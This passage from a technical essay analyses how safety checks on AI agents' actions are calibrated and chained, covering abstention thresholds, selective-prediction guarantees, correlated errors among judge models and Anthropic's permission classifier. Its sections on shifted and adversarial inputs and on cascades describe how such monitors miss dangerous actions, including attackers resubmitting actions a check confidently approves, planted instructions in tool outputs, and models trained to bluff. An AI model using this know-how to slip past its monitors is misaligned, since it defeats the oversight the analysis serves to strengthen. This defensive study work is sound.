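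Chow also showed that the error rate follows from how often the system abstains at each threshold. If a team raises its approval threshold from 1% to 1.2%, it newly approves only the actions scored between those two figures. If there are 500 of them, about 5 or 6 should be unsafe. A team can therefore estimate the effect of a new threshold from ordinary traffic, without finding out which actions were unsafe. But if the scores are wrong, the estimate will be wrong too, and the team won't be able to tell from the calculation.

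### Every scoring rule contains a threshold

Developers often train or compare checks by awarding points, without mentioning costs. The points still imply a threshold. If a right answer earns $a$ points, a wrong one loses $b$ and abstaining earns nothing, then answering with confidence $q$ is worthwhile only if $qa > (1-q)b$, or

$$q > \frac{b}{a+b}$$

The costs above give each decision a score relative to deferring. A correct approval scores +1 because it saves a review, and a wrong approval scores −99 because it costs 99 more than a review. The check should therefore approve only if it is at least 99% confident that the action is safe. A correct block scores +1 and a wrong block scores −1, so the check should block only if it is at least 50% confident that the action is unsafe.

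Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, propose this kind of scoring for tests of language models. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses $t/(1-t)$ points, which makes answering worthwhile only above confidence $t$. The penalty is 1 point for a threshold of 50%, 3 for 75% and 9 for 90%. (The paper prints 2 for 75%, but its formula gives 3. A penalty of 2 would put the threshold at about 67%.)

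Most tests have no such penalty for wrong answers. If a wrong answer and "I don't know" both score zero, the threshold is zero, and a guess with any chance of being right beats abstaining. Of the ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and the tenth gave partial credit. They prove that guessing maximises the score, and argue that developers who optimise models for such tests teach them to bluff. Their claim that this explains why hallucinations persist in finished models is plausible, but they support it with argument rather than experiment.

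They also recommend stating the threshold in the question. If the penalty for wrong answers is hidden, models can't adapt to it, and whether a cautious or a bold model scores better depends on the penalty. With a stated threshold, a tester can raise it from 75% confidence to 90% and check whether the error rate falls as it should. The same test would suit a language-model judge that approves actions.

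SV-COMP, an annual competition for software that verifies programs, has used penalties for years. Each entrant receives a program and a specification, and answers "true" (the program meets the specification), "false" or "unknown". The rules in SV-COMP's *Call for Participation* count a crash, a time-out or running out of memory as "unknown". Beyer's *Software Verification and Witness Validation* lists the points for 2024, which hadn't changed since 2021, and SV-COMP refers to the same scheme for its 2026 results.

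| Answer | If correct | If wrong | Implied threshold |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| True | +2 | −32 | 94% |
| False | +1 | −16 | 94% |
| Unknown | 0 | 0 | |

One wrong "true" cancels 16 correct ones, so a tool should answer "unknown" unless it is at least 94% sure ($32/34$). In practice the threshold is somewhat higher, because a correct answer earns points only if a separate program confirms the evidence for it. If confirmation succeeded half the time, a correct "true" would be worth 1 point on average and the threshold would rise to 97%.

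SV-COMP's points set the same confidence threshold for "true" and "false". That may suit a competition, but the company in the example wants 99% confidence before approving an action and only 50% before blocking one. A tool tuned to SV-COMP's points would approve too readily for that company and abstain on many actions it should block.

### How readily current models abstain

Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, measures how often they guess on factual questions. Alongside a net score and an accuracy figure, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* reports a "hallucination rate":

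$$\frac{\text{wrong}}{\text{wrong} + \text{partly right} + \text{not attempted}}$$

The denominator leaves out every question the model got right. A rate of 50% therefore means that, of the questions it didn't get right, the model answered half wrongly and gave a partial answer or none to the other half. It doesn't mean that half of the model's answers are false.

Among models tested at high or maximum effort, the rates differ widely. In October, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reported 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon, and 50% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. In November, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reported 59% for OpenAI's newer GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol, so OpenAI's top model had become more likely to guess when it didn't know.

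The rate can also rise when a model improves. Suppose a model gets 50 questions right and 10 wrong, and declines 40. Its hallucination rate is 20%. If it then learns the answers to 30 of the questions it declined, the rate rises to 50%, although it makes no new mistakes and the share of its answers that are wrong falls from 17% to 11%. That share is the selective risk, the error rate over only the cases a check chose to decide. Anyone choosing a judge should look at both its selective risk and how many cases it decides.

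Selective risk is about 4% for Argon, 7% for Carbon and 21% for Opus 5.5, calculated from the accuracy, hallucination rates and net scores that Artificial Analysis reported in October. The net score adds 1 point for a right answer and subtracts 1 for a wrong one, which implies a threshold of 50%. The last column rescores the same answers with a 9-point penalty for wrong ones, which implies a threshold of 90%.

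| Model | Right | Wrong | Net score, 1-point penalty | Net score, 9-point penalty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48% | about 2% | 46 | about 29 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58% | about 5% | 54 | about 16 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | about 65% | about 17% | 48 | about −91 |

Of these models, Opus 5.5 has the most right answers, Carbon has the best net score when a wrong answer loses 1 point, and Argon has the best when it loses 9. With the 99-point penalty that matches the company's approval threshold, all three would score far below zero, worse than a model that never answered. The models might abstain more if their instructions stated the heavier penalty, so this comparison is probably too harsh on those that answer more readily.

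These questions are also about facts, not about whether an action is safe, and the rates depend on which questions are included. On an earlier version of the benchmark, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) reported 15% for Argon and 51% for GPT-6 Astra. After the firm removed questions that had become too easy and revised others, Argon's rate fell to 4%, while GPT-6 Astra's barely changed. To learn how often a model will abstain when judging tool calls, a team has to test it on tool calls.

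### When nobody can state the harm

A company can estimate $B$ and $c$ from records of delays and reviewers' time, but it often has to guess $L$. One manager may value the loss of a customer database at 10,000 times the cost of a review, and another at a million times. Their approval thresholds would then be 0.01% and 0.0001%. To show with 95% confidence that approved actions meet the second threshold, a team would need to observe about three million of them with no unsafe ones. The company may also set $L$ too low if most of the harm falls on other people.

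Kalai and colleagues consider penalties based on real-world harm impractical for benchmarks, because the harm depends on the problem, the application and the users. They would rather state a threshold openly, even an arbitrary one. Their objection is weaker for a company that runs one agent for one purpose, because the company knows much more about its application than a benchmark designer does. But the company still can't tell from this how much harm a disaster that has never happened would cause.

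The two managers may not need to agree on $L$. The blocking threshold, $1 - c/B$, doesn't contain it. Once $L$ is so large that nobody can show a score to be accurate at $c/L$, neither manager can justify letting the check approve anything on its own. Both should then block actions scored above 50% and send the rest to a reviewer. The exact value of $L$ matters mainly for moderate harms, which are easier to estimate because they happen more often.

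Another option is to replace the cost with a hard limit on error, such as "at most 1% of the actions we allow may be unsafe". The system can then allow as many actions as possible within that limit, starting with those it rates least likely to be unsafe. Nobody has to decide how bad a disaster would be, and an auditor can check afterwards whether the system stayed within the limit.

However, a limit on the average can let some quite dangerous actions through, because the safe actions dilute the average. In the example, the 800 actions scored at 0.5% include 4 unsafe ones, well within the 1% limit. The system could also allow 44 of the actions scored at 10%, because about 8.4 unsafe actions among 844 is still just under 1%. Under the cost rule, allowing each of those 44 actions would cost 10, while reviewing it would cost 1.

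Applying the 1% limit to each action separately avoids this, but it is the same as choosing $c/L = 0.01$, so a limit on error still involves a judgment about harm. People may still find it easier to agree on an error rate than on how to value harm. For actions that could cause a disaster, the company can set the limit at zero and require a sound verdict or a hold.

### Abstaining on everything difficult

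As Kalai and colleagues note, a model that always answers "I don't know" never makes an error. MiniCPM5-1B, a tiny model that presumably knows few of the answers, had the lowest hallucination rate that Artificial Analysis listed for the older version of AA-Omniscience, at 1%. If a company rewards a check only for avoiding mistakes, it may get one that passes every difficult case to someone else.

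Scoring rules that give points for correct answers are less vulnerable to constant abstention. An SV-COMP entrant that always answers "unknown" scores zero, behind any tool that decides some cases reliably. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* addresses the problem by scoring accuracy separately, giving it 10% of a model's overall index score and the absence of hallucination 5%.

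Even a sensible penalty can discourage learning. Under the +1 and −99 rule, a check that improves from 50% to 90% confidence on a hard action gains nothing, because it should abstain either way. With no penalty, its expected score would rise from 0.5 to 0.9. A check trained only on the strict rule could therefore learn to abstain on hard cases before it gets good enough to decide any of them. Training with several stated thresholds might help, because at a threshold of 50% the same improvement raises the expected score from 0 to 0.8. Once the check is nearly good enough, improvement raises its score much more under the strict rule than with no penalty. Going from 98% to 99.9% confidence raises the expected score from 0 to 0.9 under the strict rule, compared with a gain of about 0.02 with no penalty.

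Some abstention on hard cases is correct. If a wrong approval costs 100 times as much as a review, a check that is 95% sure should defer. A company that wants fewer deferrals should get a better check or reconsider the costs it assigned.

A company can also require a minimum coverage, but the requirement has to apply to the cases the verifier left undecided, or to a fixed set of hard cases with known answers. In the running example, the verifier alone decides 90% of actions, so if the company required the whole pipeline to decide 80%, the second check could defer all 1,000 remaining actions and still comply.

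Suppose the second check must settle at least 900 of those 1,000 actions. With the two thresholds it settles 840, so it must decide 60 more. Blocking 60 of the actions scored at 10% adds the least to the total cost, raising it from 600 to 648, and lets no additional unsafe actions run. Allowing those 60 instead would let about 6 more unsafe actions run. A coverage requirement should therefore make the check block when it has to decide an action it would otherwise abstain on, at least where blocking is itself safe. This matters most when someone is deliberately sending the check ambiguous actions, because a requirement to decide would otherwise force it to approve some of them.

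## Selective prediction: what a statistical guarantee covers

Cost-based thresholds work as intended only if the scores are correct. A company that can't rely on this can still use the scores to rank actions, then measure how often the check is wrong at each cut-off on cases with known answers. The check answers when it is confident enough and otherwise abstains. This approach, called selective prediction, can provide a narrow statistical guarantee.

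### Selective risk and the risk-coverage curve

Suppose a check gives each case an uncertainty score $U$ and decides the case only if $U$ is at most some threshold $t$. Then:

$$\text{coverage}(t) = P(U \le t), \qquad \text{selective risk}(t) = P(\text{wrong} \mid U \le t)$$

The risk-coverage curve plots risk against coverage for every $t$. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) credits El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010) with formalising this trade-off.

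In the running example, a sound verifier leaves 1,000 actions undecided, 40 of them unsafe. Suppose the second check can only approve an action or pass it on, so that its only possible mistake is to approve an unsafe one. With the scores from the previous section, the curve has three points:

| Approve actions scored at | Coverage | Unsafe among approved | Selective risk |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
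| 0.5% | 80% | 4 of 800 | 0.5% |
| 10% or less | 96% | 20 of 960 | 2.1% |
| 50% or less | 100% | 40 of 1,000 | 4% |

The last row shows that a target can be too easy to meet. A check that approves everything has a selective risk of 4%, so it would meet a 5% target without stopping any unsafe actions. When unsafe actions are rare, a useful target has to be well below their share of all actions.

### Calibrating a threshold on labelled cases

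A company doesn't know the true curve, so it has to estimate it from a sample:

1. It collects cases like the ones the check will face. Here that means actions the verifier couldn't decide.
2. People establish whether each action was safe.
3. The company runs the check on every case and records the scores.
4. For a candidate threshold, it counts the accepted cases, $n$, and the errors among them, $k$.
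5. It works out how high the true error rate could plausibly be, given those counts.
6. If this upper bound is below the target, the threshold passes. The company fixes it and uses it on new cases.

The usual upper bound comes from Clopper and Pearson (1934). For 95% confidence, it is the error rate $r$ at which $k$ or fewer errors would turn up only 5% of the time:

$$\sum_{i=0}^{k} \binom{n}{i} r^i (1-r)^{n-i} = 0.05$$

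With 10 errors in 500 accepted cases, the observed error rate is 2% and the bound is about 3.4%. This threshold would meet a 5% target but not a 3% target.

Certifying a low error rate takes a lot of data. If there are no errors, the equation reduces to $(1-r)^n = 0.05$, so certifying a rate of 0.1% takes about 3,000 approved cases. A single error raises that to about 4,700. In the running example, the verifier leaves a tenth of actions undecided, and the check approves 80% of those at the strictest cut-off. Collecting 3,000 approved cases would therefore take about 37,500 actions. No amount of data brings the bound to zero, so this method can't support the claim that no unsafe action runs.

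The guarantee holds even if the scores are poor. If they were random, every threshold in the example would have a selective risk of about 4%, none would be likely to pass a 1% target, and the check would abstain on everything. Better scores improve coverage. Badshah and colleagues, whose judge searches the web when it is unsure, trained a model to predict when the judge would be right. Using the model's predictions as scores raised coverage on one question set from 4% to 44% at the same error target.

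A small calibration sample also reduces coverage. On that question set, with a target error rate of 20%, their system decided 55% of cases after calibrating on 200 examples and 77% after calibrating on 1,500. The error rate stayed below the target both times.

### Why searching for a threshold needs a correction

The bound has a 5% chance of being too low for any one threshold. A company that tries many thresholds and keeps the one with the best coverage is more likely to choose one whose bound is too low. Suppose 20 thresholds all have true error rates just above the target. Each could pass by luck up to 5% of the time, so if the tests were independent, at least one would pass up to 64% of the time. In practice, the thresholds accept many of the same cases, which reduces the problem but doesn't remove it.

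The Bonferroni correction is one solution. Another is to fix the order of the tests in advance, starting with the strictest threshold and stopping at the first failure. The company can then end up with a bad threshold only if the first bad one in the sequence passes its test, which happens at most 5% of the time. The tests therefore need no further correction, however many there are. The first threshold must still accept enough cases to be able to pass. For a 10% target, that means at least 29 accepted cases, even if none are errors.

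Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Stability-Compensated Threshold Calibration for Selection-Conditioned Risk Control in Large Language Models*, show that a published method called LEC can exceed its target error rate. LEC chooses the loosest threshold that passes a test on the calibration data. They constructed a case with 25 calibration examples and a 20% target in which LEC's true error rate is 20.8%. On real questions LEC stayed close to its target, and its worst error rate was 20.23%, on a set of trivia questions. Their corrected method answered at most 39% of the questions in that set with any model, compared with up to 64% for LEC.

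Both methods give a weaker guarantee than the Clopper-Pearson procedure. They control the error rate only on average over the calibration samples a company might have drawn. An average of 1% could mean that half of companies get thresholds with a 0.2% error rate and half get 1.8%. A company that calibrates once needs to know about its own threshold, so the high-probability guarantee from Clopper-Pearson is more useful to it.

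### Trust or Escalate

*Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2025) applied fixed-order testing to language-model judges. Each judge receives two answers to a request and either predicts which one most people would prefer or abstains.

Selective prediction needs a usable confidence score. GPT-4's own probabilities were too high. On a set of chatbot answers, its confidence differed from how often people agreed with it by about 22 percentage points on average. An alternative called Simulated Annotators prompts the model five times. Each prompt shows five of one person's past choices and asks the model to predict that person's next choice. The system averages the five predictions, so confidence is low when the simulated people disagree. This cut the gap to about 10 points on the chatbot answers, and from about 20 points to 4 on a set of summaries.

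Imitating real people may explain only a small part of the improvement. When Jung and colleagues replaced the choices in the examples with random ones, the gaps were 11 and 8 points, so at least three-quarters of the improvement seems to come from averaging over varied prompts.

The judges form a chain from cheap to expensive: Mistral-7B, then GPT-3.5, then GPT-4. Calibration works through them in order:

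1. The first judge gets a threshold from all the labelled cases, usually 500.
2. The system removes the cases that this judge accepts.
3. The second judge gets its threshold from the remaining cases, and the third from whatever the second leaves.
4. If the whole chain may miss its target 10% of the time, each of the three judges gets a third of that allowance.

Each judge's error rate is therefore measured on the cases that reach it, which avoids the selection effect described earlier. The chain's error rate is a weighted average of the three judges' rates, so if all three meet the target, the chain does too.

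Jung and colleagues repeated the procedure on 1,000 random splits of the data. At least 90% of the runs should have met the target, and slightly more than 90% did:

| Task | Target agreement with people | Coverage | Share of decided cases that reached GPT-4 | Runs that met the target |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Summaries (TL;DR) | 90% | 55.7% | 43.5% | 90.8% |
| Chatbot answers (ChatArena) | 85% | 63.2% | 17.5% | 91.0% |
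| Judge benchmark (Auto-J) | 80% | 42.6% | 28.9% | 90.2% |

Without abstaining, GPT-4 agreed with people 78.5% of the time on ChatArena and 63.2% on Auto-J.

Simpler ways of choosing a threshold did much worse. Taking GPT-4's confidence at face value met the target in 42% of runs on the summaries and 0.1% on ChatArena. Choosing the threshold whose observed error rate was just below the target, with no margin for sampling error, met the target in about half of runs. The coverage figures are out of date because these models are now old, but newer models need a margin just as much, because their error rates are also estimated from a sample.

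The guarantee covers agreement with human preferences, which can differ from the truth. In one of the paper's examples, a user asks who Nikola Tesla was. One answer is "A great electrical engineer", and the other is a long paragraph that calls Tesla "she". The judge and every annotator preferred the paragraph, so the verdict counts as correct.

A judge's agreement with people doesn't guarantee safety either. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users accept 93% of permission prompts, so a judge that approved every action would agree with them 93% of the time and meet a 90% agreement target. To calibrate a safety check, a company needs labels that record whether each action was safe, and those cost much more to produce than a record of what users clicked.

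### Returning a shortlist

Some tasks offer more than two options, such as choosing the best of ten drafts. With two options, a judge's favourite gets at least half of the probability, but with twenty it may get very little even when it is right. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found in *Localize-Then-Decide Guarantees for LLM Judgments* that confidence becomes a worse guide as options are added. They compared pairs of confidence thresholds to see how often the judge agreed with people less at the stricter one. For one large model judging summaries, this happened in 14% of pairs with five options and 34% with twenty. If confidence were useless, the figure would be about 50%.

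The method has two stages. In the first stage, the judge ranks the options in each labelled case, and the system records the human favourite's rank. If the favourite was in the top three about 90% of the time, the system will shortlist the top three in new cases. In the second stage, the system picks one option from the shortlist if the judge's lead for that option exceeds a calibrated threshold. Otherwise it abstains, and a person or a stronger model has three options to consider instead of ten. If each stage may be wrong 10% of the time, the picks should match the human favourite at least $0.9 \times 0.9 = 81\%$ of the time.

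With ten options and GPT-OSS-120B, the strongest judge tested, the two-stage method picked an answer in 64% to 72% of cases and met the 81% target in 95% to 97% of runs. A one-stage version with the same confidence score picked an answer in 50% to 58% of cases and met the target in 72% to 79% of runs.

Li and colleagues attribute the one-stage failures to the poor link between confidence and agreement. That can't be the whole explanation if the thresholds were tested in a fixed order, because a poor link should then reduce coverage without invalidating the guarantee. Noise in the test samples may have contributed. The two-stage guarantee also assumes that the favourite is missing from the shortlist no more often when the judge is confident. This held in their data but may not hold elsewhere.

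The shortlist is least reliable when people most need it, which is when the system hands the decision to them. Suppose the favourite is missing from 10% of all shortlists but only 2% of those where the system makes a pick. If the system picks in 70% of cases, the favourite is missing from about 29% of the shortlists it hands over.

Shortlists also don't help decide whether an action is safe. There are only two possible verdicts, so a shortlist that contains both is the same as no verdict.

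### A confidence gate that failed on new data

Companies often test two versions of a web page on real visitors to see which one sells more. In *The Judge Knows When It Knows* (2026), Dooskin asks whether a language model can predict the winner from screenshots. Dooskin's company, Squoosh, sells such predictions, so it had an incentive to report success, but most of the results are negative.

The judge was a panel of 16 to 20 votes from Gemini 3 Flash. The paper measures skill with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for agreement no better than chance and 1 for perfect agreement. On 150 past tests with a statistically significant winner, kappa was 0.108, with a 95% interval that included zero. The panel then abstained unless the vote was at least as lopsided as 16 to 4. It decided about half of the tests, and kappa on the significant ones rose to 0.311, with an interval from 0.025 to 0.555.

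Dooskin compared four options on the same data, and only the 16-to-4 rule had an interval that excluded zero on the significant tests. This weakens the evidence that the rule could identify when the judge was right. Before trying the judge on 109 held-out tests, the company committed to a stricter rule, which required a unanimous vote and had given a kappa of about 0.35 on earlier data.

The unanimous panel decided 33 of the 109 tests and was right on 25 of them. Always choosing the new version of the page would have been right on 31. The panel chose the old version six times and was wrong each time, and it chose the new version in both tests that the old version had won. Kappa between the panel's choices and the test results was −0.100.

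Dooskin calls the result inconclusive, which is fair. Confirming the gain would have taken about 140 decided cases, and the held-out test didn't use the 16-to-4 rule that had looked best. Still, the only attempt to reproduce the gain on new data failed.

Nothing in the judge's behaviour would have revealed the failure. The panel decided 30% of the new tests, close to the 28% it had decided before. An earlier run had judged 31 of the same tests, and its calls matched on all 31. A company that monitored only how often its judge abstained and whether it repeated itself would have thought everything was fine. (The votes were also far from independent, a problem that matters more when checks are chained.)

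Many of the labels were also unreliable, since about 44% of the recorded winners came from tests without a statistically significant result. The judge agreed with these labels more than with the reliable ones. Dooskin suspects that the model and the people who compiled the records shared the same beliefs about what makes a good page. A threshold calibrated on such labels could pass every statistical test and still show little more than that the model and the compilers have the same bias.

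### Undecided cases and single cases

The guarantee covers only the cases that the check accepts. The rest are usually more dangerous than average, because the check has removed the easy ones. In the running example, 1% of all actions are unsafe, compared with 4% of those the verifier can't decide and 18% of the 200 that the second check does not approve at the strictest cut-off. Whatever handles those 200 actions needs separate evidence that it is reliable.

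The guarantee also covers only the average rate of unsafe approvals, not the risk of any single action. If 0.5% of approved actions are unsafe, a particular database deletion among them could still be almost certain to cause harm.

Even the average can miss the target, because a 95% guarantee allows up to one calibration in 20 to produce a bad threshold. A company that recalibrates every week could therefore get two or three bad thresholds a year without knowing which ones.

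### Shifted and adversarial inputs

Calibration assumes that new cases come from the same source as the labelled ones. Jung and colleagues tested a mild violation of this assumption by calibrating on answers from one set of chatbots and judging answers from another. More than 90% of runs still met the target, but coverage at the 85% target was 55%, against 63% in the main experiment. There is no similar evidence for larger changes. Badshah and colleagues say that any change to the task, the judge or the model being judged requires a new calibration.

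Improving the verifier can also invalidate the threshold. Suppose the second check approves 800 actions, 4 of them unsafe, so its selective risk is 0.5%. A new rule then lets the verifier approve 600 of the safe actions itself. The second check now approves 200 actions, including the same 4 unsafe ones, and its selective risk rises to 2%. This breaks a 1% target even though no additional unsafe action runs. A company can avoid this false alarm by stating its target as a share of all actions, but it still has to recalibrate the second check.

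An attacker is worse than an ordinary shift because they can look for unsafe actions that the check confidently approves. If they find one such kind of action and submit it 20 times, the check approves 24 unsafe actions out of 820, or 2.9%. The calibration does not limit how many more they can submit. The statistical guarantee is therefore reasonable protection against an agent's ordinary mistakes, but not against someone trying to get past the check.

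### Subgroups

A check with an acceptable average error rate can still do badly on one group of actions. In the running example, 40 of the 800 approved actions might be deletions. If all 4 unsafe actions are among them, 10% of the approved deletions are unsafe, though the overall rate is 0.5%.

Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) showed in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* that abstaining can make such differences worse. They trained image and text classifiers on five datasets and let them abstain when confidence was low. Average accuracy rose on all five, but on a dataset of celebrity photographs, accuracy for the worst-served group fell as the classifier abstained more, because its wrong predictions for that group were often its most confident ones. On a language task, abstaining on half the cases raised the worst group's accuracy from 65% to 75%, while the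 next-worst group's rose from 77% to 95%.

One of their datasets, which is used to train classifiers to detect fluid around the lungs in chest X-rays, shows how this can happen. Doctors often drain this fluid with a chest tube, so a classifier can learn to rely on the tube. It may then be confidently wrong about patients who have fluid but no tube, who may not have been treated yet. Jones and colleagues found that abstaining helped every group when they trained classifiers to be about equally accurate on all of them, but this required knowing each training example's group.

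These classifiers are much older than today's language models, but *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (Salem, Pontes and colleagues, 2026) reports a related problem in three small language models. With a single threshold for all questions and a 10% error target, a moderate change in the mix of easy and hard questions pushed the error rate above the target in up to 47% of trials. Even without a change in the mix, the error rate exceeded 10% in 9% to 11% of trials, although the guarantee allowed at most 5%. Salem and colleagues attribute this to the small calibration sample. The lack of a correction for choosing among 100 thresholds may also have contributed.

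Separate thresholds for easy, medium and hard questions worked much better on ARC, a set of school science questions. The two more accurate models had no violations in 500 trials, which is compatible with a true violation rate of up to about 0.6%. But one model's coverage fell from 85% to 48% and the other's from 70% to 48%. On a harder set of questions, these models either abstained on everything or, in one case, still exceeded the target for some group.

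For an agent, the natural groups are types of action, such as payments, deletions and emails. Certifying an error rate of at most 0.1% for each of five types, with 95% confidence in all five at once, takes about 4,600 error-free approvals of each type, or 23,000 in total. An agent may never propose 4,600 deletions of a customer database. A company can't get this kind of evidence for actions that rare, so it must either get a sound verdict or hold the action.

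## Cascades: how errors combine when checks are chained

A calibrated check passes the cases it cannot decide to something else, often another model. Engineers call this chain a cascade. Its error rate depends on how often each check errs, which check makes the final decision, and whether the checks err on the same actions.

### Three arrangements

Suppose two checks, A and B, review unsafe actions. A misses a share $m_A$ of them, and B misses a share $m_B$. B also misses a share $c$ of the actions that A misses.

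- If every check must approve, an unsafe action runs only when both checks miss it. The miss rate is $m_A c$.
- If any one approval is enough, an unsafe action runs when either check misses it. Adding the two miss rates counts the actions that both miss twice, so the miss rate is $m_A + m_B - m_A c$.
- If each check decides or passes on, A approves a share $a$ of the unsafe actions outright and passes a share $d$ to B, which approves a share $r$ of those. The miss rate is $a + dr$.

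Suppose checks A and B each miss 10% of errors. If their misses are independent, B misses 10% of the errors that A missed, but if they tend to miss the same errors, B might miss 60% of them.

| Arrangement | Miss rate if independent | Miss rate if B misses 60% of what A missed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Every check must approve | 1% | 6% |
| Any one approval is enough | 19% | 14% |

If two checks make the same mistakes, requiring both to approve an action loses most of its benefit. Shared mistakes do less harm when one approval is enough, because a bad action would then run even if only one check missed it.

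The effect on false alarms is the opposite. If two checks each wrongly block 5% of safe actions and their errors are independent, requiring both approvals blocks 9.75% of safe actions, while accepting either approval blocks 0.25%.

When check A either decides on an action or passes it to check B, the selection effect described earlier applies to B. Suppose A approves 4% of unsafe actions and passes on 30%. If B misses 10% of the unsafe actions it receives, the same rate as for unsafe actions overall, the cascade misses 7%. If A passes on the hard cases and B misses 30% of them, the cascade misses 13%, which is worse than B alone. The composition formula for a sound verifier and its fallback is the special case of this arrangement where $a$ is zero.

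### Checks that make the same mistakes

The 60% figure is realistic for current models. It corresponds to a correlation of about 0.56 between the two checks' misses. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) found the same average correlation among the errors of GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 when they judged which of two responses was better. Each judge was right 91% to 93% of the time, but they erred together 7.7 times as often as they would if their errors were independent. On a second dataset, about the safety of responses, the judges averaged 71% accuracy and their majority vote scored 68%.

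Using a model from a different company for the second check may not help much. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors overlap more between models from the same developer and between more accurate models. In newer tests by Hossain and colleagues, frontier judges from different providers had an average correlation of 0.42, about the same as the 0.40 among three Gemini models.

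Frontier judges' errors were much less correlated with those of small open-weight judges, at only 0.07, so a poor judge can be a useful second check. Suppose a frontier judge misses 8% of unsafe actions. If misses are correlated to the same degree as these errors, adding another frontier judge that must also approve cuts the joint miss rate to about 4.8%. Adding an open-weight judge that is wrong 34% of the time cuts it to about 3.6%. However, the open-weight judge would also block about a third of safe actions.

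Voting doesn't correct shared mistakes either. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that a majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3% on legal questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but when models were wrong, they usually chose the same wrong answer.

Anthropic has published enough data to compare the arrangements on real checks. In a study from August 2026, 1,053 paid testers each saw one clearly dangerous command among ordinary permission prompts. Claude Code's classifier judged the same commands. It blocked 800 that the testers approved, and the testers blocked 6 that it approved. Together with the totals for each, these counts give the miss rate of every combination:

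| Who must approve | Dangerous commands that would run |
| --- | --- |
| Tester alone | 86.4% |
| Classifier alone | 11.0% |
| Both | 10.4% |
| Either one | 87.0% |

The testers were a very weak check. Giving them a veto still helped slightly, but if their approval had overridden the classifier, most of the commands it caught would have gone through. The testers were also weakest where the classifier needed help, catching 5% of the commands it missed and 15% of the ones it caught.

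*Agentic Security* (2026), a study of AI-driven security testing, recommends making the second stage differ meaningfully from the first, for example in the kind of evidence it uses. Claude Code does this in one place. A scanner checks tool outputs for planted instructions, and the classifier that approves actions never receives those outputs. Text that gets past the scanner therefore can't influence the classifier directly, but it can influence the agent whose actions the classifier reviews.

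### Anthropic's two-stage classifier

The classifier has two stages. In the version that Anthropic described in March 2026, a fast filter reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls and judges whether the latest action should be blocked, with instructions to err on the side of blocking. If the filter passes the action, the action runs. If not, the same model reviews the same input again, with instructions to reason carefully, and makes the final decision.

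An action therefore runs if either stage approves it, so this is a case of "any one approval is enough". The published error rates show the downside of this rule. The last row is calculated from the other two.

| | Safe actions blocked (10,000 real actions) | Overeager actions missed (52 real actions) | Data leaks missed (1,000 synthetic attempts) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fast filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
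| Filter, then careful review | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |
| Share of the filter's catches that the review releases | 95% | 11% | 4% |

For the overeager actions, the filter catches 93.4% and the whole pipeline catches 83%, so the review releases

$$1 - \frac{0.83}{0.934} \approx 11\%$$

of the dangerous actions that the filter had stopped. With only 52 actions in the sample, that is five or six releases, and the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 4% to 24%. (6.6% of 52 is not a whole number of actions, so Anthropic presumably averaged several runs.) The synthetic figures rest on a much larger sample, but they concern attempts that Anthropic generated to test the classifier.

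The review is still good at telling safe actions from dangerous ones. One measure of this, described in *Agentic Security*, is the share of dangerous actions a stage flags divided by the share of safe actions it flags. This ratio is about 11 for the filter and about 19 for the review, counting only the actions that reach the review, and the two ratios multiply. If 1% of all actions are dangerous, about 10% of the actions the filter flags are dangerous, and about 68% of the actions both stages flag are dangerous. A review that copied the filter would have a ratio of 1 and leave the figure at 10%.

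Whether the trade is worthwhile depends on how much harm an unsafe action does compared with a wrongful block. In the running example, a sound verifier leaves 1,000 actions undecided, 40 of them unsafe. At these rates, the filter alone would let through about 3 unsafe actions and block 82 safe ones. With the review, about 7 unsafe actions get through and 4 safe ones are blocked, as before. The review lets through one more unsafe action for about every 19 safe ones it frees, so it is worthwhile only if an unsafe action does less than about 19 times as much harm as a wrongful block. That seems plausible for files the agent can restore, but much less so for a production database.

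Anthropic added the review because false alarms add up over a long task. If an agent took 100 safe actions, the filter would almost certainly flag at least one. With the review, the chance of at least one false alarm falls to about 33% if the false alarms are independent.

The review never sees the actions that the filter approves, so the pipeline misses at least the 6.6% that the filter misses, however good the review becomes. To go lower, Anthropic would have to improve the filter or send more actions to the review.

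Claude Code lets the agent use read-only tools and edit files inside the project without consulting the classifier. BestHub's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* describes an outside stress test in which 160 of 253 actions reached the classifier. Auto mode missed 70% of the dangerous actions among those 160 and 81% of the dangerous actions overall. The scenarios varied in how vague the user's instructions were, and a language model did much of the labelling, so these rates are weak evidence about ordinary use. But they show that a miss rate measured at the classifier can understate the miss rate of the whole system.

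### Cascades that screen for misuse

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes another Anthropic cascade, which stops people from extracting dangerous knowledge about chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. A linear probe, a very small classifier applied to the model's internal activity, screens every conversation. It adds almost no computation because the model has already produced that activity. When the probe's score is high enough, the conversation goes to a separate classifier built from a small language model.

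In a month of trials on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, the probe escalated about 5.5% of it, and the system would have refused 0.05%. So fewer than one in a hundred escalated conversations would have ended in a refusal. Since almost all traffic is presumably harmless, the false-alarm rate is at most about 0.05%.

The miss rate is harder to establish, because nobody knows how many real attacks got through. Anthropic instead paid people to attack the system and counted the serious weaknesses they found:

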